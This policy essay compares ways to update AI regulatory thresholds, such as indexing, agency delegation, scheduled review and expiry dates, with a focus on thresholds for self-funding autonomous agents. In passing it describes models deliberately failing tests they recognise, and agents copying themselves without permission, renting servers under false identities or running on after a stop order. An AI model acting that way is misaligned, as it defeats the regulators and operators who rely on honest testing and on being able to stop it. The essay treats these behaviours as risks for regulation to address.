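| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Democratic control | Lobbying | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic indexing | Days or weeks | Known formula, unpredictable number | Legislature approves the formula once | Mostly over the formula | Distorting the prices in the index |
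| Agency with delegated power | Months | Fair, if changes come with notice | Indirect | Before every decision | Timing disclosures around reviews |
| Scheduled legislative review | A year or more | High between reviews | Direct | Before every vote | Staying just under an outdated number |
| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Low as the date approaches | Direct | Opponents only need to block renewal | Waiting for the rule to lapse |
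| Rule about conduct or capability | No update for price changes | Depends on how clear the words are | Courts and regulators fill in details | Over definitions | Hiding conduct or failing tests on purpose |

**Automatic indexing** updates a threshold without an official having to propose an unpopular change. The EU AI Act doesn't use it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act provides for updates to its computation limit but contains no formula for them. Erben and colleagues considered tying that limit to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's size. They worried that developers couldn't plan around a moving limit and that leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. Companies could also influence an AI price index. Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, so a company could affect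 it by listing extra models that few people buy.

A formula also can't detect when its assumptions have failed. If agents found a way to earn money that made the original threshold pointless, the formula would still correctly adjust that threshold for token prices.

Delegated power lets an agency use judgment without waiting for a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the European Commission's delegated acts as an example. Critics could argue that changing the threshold can bring new people under the law. The European Parliament can object to an update, but this only partly addresses the concern.

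The Commission's record so far shows that an agency may not use its power to update a threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher limit to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, even though observers expected tens of models to pass the limit within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A quick increase may not have been right, but almost nobody involved seems to have wanted to keep the old number.

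Changes in government can also reverse an agency's work. Mehta gives the example of the US council that decides which financial firms are important enough for stricter supervision. It tightened its approach in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly undo that.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more broadly against writing specific rules to keep up with technology. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping such rules and the most money to spend on it. Procedural requirements also make rulemaking so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it and rely on informal guidance, which is harder for the public to challenge. These are good reasons to limit what the agency decides. If the law fixes the workload, the minimum result and the formula, lobbyists have much less to argue about than if the agency can pick any number it considers appropriate.

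**Scheduled legislative review** gives elected politicians the most control. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the yearly recommendations under that law make its definitions adaptable. But if costs fall fivefold each year, a dollar threshold would be five times too high by the end of the year, even if the legislature acted promptly on each recommendation. A yearly vote is better suited to setting the rule's purpose and how it measures costs, which shouldn't need to change so often.

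**Expiry dates** force a decision, but usually come too late for a number that depends on AI costs. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. A self-funding threshold left unchanged for that long would end up 4.6 times too high if costs fell 40% a year, and 125 times too high if they fell fivefold a year.

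A short expiry date would avoid this, but opponents of the rule could then end it by delaying the renewal. It would be safer to keep the rule in force and let only the threshold figure expire. If nobody adopted a new figure in time, the threshold would automatically become the latest published cost of the reference workload, so people who want an outdated threshold would no longer gain from delay.

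Rules without a monetary threshold don't need updating when token prices change. A conduct rule might prohibit an agent's operator from letting it rent servers under a false identity, copy itself without permission or keep running after an order to stop. Dickinson would go further and rely mainly on general law, arguing that fraud and harm are the same wrongs whatever technology is involved. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also describes advantages of open-ended standards, which let regulators respond to risks that nobody listed in advance. But it adds that regulators need up-to-date information to use these standards well, so monitoring is still necessary.

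General law's weakness is that it applies mostly after the harm and needs someone to hold responsible, which is a problem if an agent's operator has disappeared. Dickinson's argument is stronger for agents with an identifiable owner, as most agents today probably have.

Rules based on capability can apply earlier, but they depend on tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the main trigger for its proposed rules because evaluations can't cover every possible risk. It would use them to adjust a simpler threshold over time. Mehta also cites evidence that models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defends simple thresholds because regulators find them easier to administer and companies can predict whether they apply, but it insists that any threshold written into law must be changeable.

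None of these methods helps if the rule applies to the wrong thing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even a threshold that adjusts itself has problems if it regulates individual AI models instead of the companies that make them. A self-funding threshold could similarly apply to the combined income of all the agents a person runs, so that splitting income among ten of them wouldn't avoid it. Abandoned agents have no operator, so the rule would have to group them in some other way, such as by shared wallets or a common original copy.

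A combination of methods seems better than any single one. The legislature could set the purpose, the minimum result and the tolerable error, and review them every year or two. An agency would price the workload, apply the formula and have to explain any departure from it. Conduct rules would apply at any income. As a further safeguard, Casper and colleagues suggest letting cost and computation each trigger a requirement independently, so that either can cover cases the other misses. Similarly, an agent might come under the rule either by passing the income threshold or by renting a server for a copy of itself. An outdated threshold would then matter less, because an agent with little income would still be covered if it started copying itself.

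### Signs that a threshold has gone stale

A threshold can become outdated between reviews, or because the reviews measure the wrong thing. One sign is that trivial programs meet it. An agency can test for this by keeping a few simple scripts as permanent examples, such as one that rents a server and resells storage, and checking at each review whether the rule would cover them. It can also check how much risk it found in the agents it has investigated, since Erben and colleagues treat repeated findings of minimal risk as a reason to raise a threshold. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says that an overly broad definition puts unnecessary regulation on fairly harmless systems. For self-funding, raising the minimum capability may be better than raising the income requirement, which would also exempt capable agents with low upkeep.

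Conversely, the threshold may be too high if worrying agents fall below it. Reports of fraud, unauthorised copying or abandoned agents are the best place to look for them. If several of the agents involved could have paid for themselves but earned less than the threshold, it is too high. If they earned nothing because a sponsor was paying, lowering the threshold won't help, and the rule needs a condition about conduct or capability. A cluster of agents earning just under the threshold is also suspicious, especially if the same people control them.

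Disagreement among assessors is easier to measure. An agency could give the same agent's records to two teams and compare their estimates of its upkeep. If the rule tolerates a twofold error and the estimates differ threefold, whether the agent passes may depend on which team assessed it. The teams may have counted hardware, free credits or an owner's unpaid work differently, and the agency would need to settle how to count them in its accounting rules before changing the threshold. More frequent reviews wouldn't fix the disagreement, because both teams would be using the same prices.
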